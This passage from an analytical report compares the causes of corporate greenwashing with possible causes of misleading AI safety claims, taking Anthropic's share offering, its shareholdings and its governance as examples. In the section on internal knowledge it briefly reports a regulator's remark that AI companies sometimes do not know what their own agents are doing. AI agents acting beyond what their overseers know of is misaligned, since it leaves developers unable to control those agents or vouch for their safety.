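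Scrutiny may also discourage honest warnings. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers a hoax. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that companies' warnings might be part of their marketing and that a company shouldn't sell a system it considers very dangerous. A developer facing such criticism could decide to say less about risks, much as some companies keep quiet about their environmental work.

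Scrutiny is a partial counterpart. It has led developers to respond publicly and give some access, but nobody has established whether it makes their disclosures less selective overall.

### Inside the companies

Delmas and Burbano argue, mostly by analogy with other kinds of misconduct, that rewards inside a firm can encourage misleading claims. AI companies give their staff a large financial interest in how investors see the company. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first*.

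Anthropic's staff, like the manager in Lyon and Maxwell's model, could gain from a high share price before bad news comes out. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year. Anyone who sold before bad news emerged would lose much less from it. But people who plan to keep their shares for years have a reason to prevent a disaster, so large holdings don't only encourage deception.

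Anthropic's legal structure should restrain commercial pressure somewhat. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with its social mission, and a separate trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety. Research on ordinary companies' boards gives little guidance on whether such a structure makes public claims more accurate.

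Poor information inside a company can also lead it to make misleading claims unintentionally. Virkkunen said that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company in that position can overstate its safety in good faith. The EU's monitoring duties could reduce this problem, as environmental management systems might for polluters.

The evidence on organisational drivers therefore covers incentives and knowledge, but not how developers write safety claims, who checks them, or whether anyone's bonus depends on them. The FTC's subpoenas and the states' lawsuits could reveal some internal records on these points.

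The counterpart for individual habits of thought is rated unsupported because no evidence is specific enough to justify a higher rating. Amodei said at the share offering that the most difficult safety work "lies ahead of us", which could reflect either procrastination or realism. Even in environmental research, Song and colleagues found that leaders' recorded traits predicted greenwashing less well than finances and governance did. To test for optimistic bias, researchers could ask AI executives to forecast incidents or the completion of safety work, then compare the forecasts with what happens.

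| Driver | Environmental evidence | AI evidence to December 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak regulation | Mixed results from rule changes | Specific rules on safety claims are new and little tested. Regulators have begun investigations | Clear, but weakening |
| Competitors | Good evidence that firms copy practices, weaker evidence that they copy greenwashing | Safety policies depend on rivals' conduct, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators | Clear |
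| Investors | Some reward green scores, while others treat commitments as costs | Strong commercial pressure, but no sign of a reward for safety claims | Partial |
| Customers | Green images improve opinions of a brand in experiments | No experiment or sales data showing that safety claims win customers | Unsupported |
| Scrutiny | Associated with less selective disclosure, but can also lead to silence | Critics draw responses from developers but depend on them for access | Partial |
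| Organisational drivers | Inconclusive on boards, little direct evidence on incentives | Large shareholdings and gaps in internal knowledge, but no evidence on how claims get written | Partial |
| Individual drivers | Mostly analogy with other decisions | No direct test | Unsupported |
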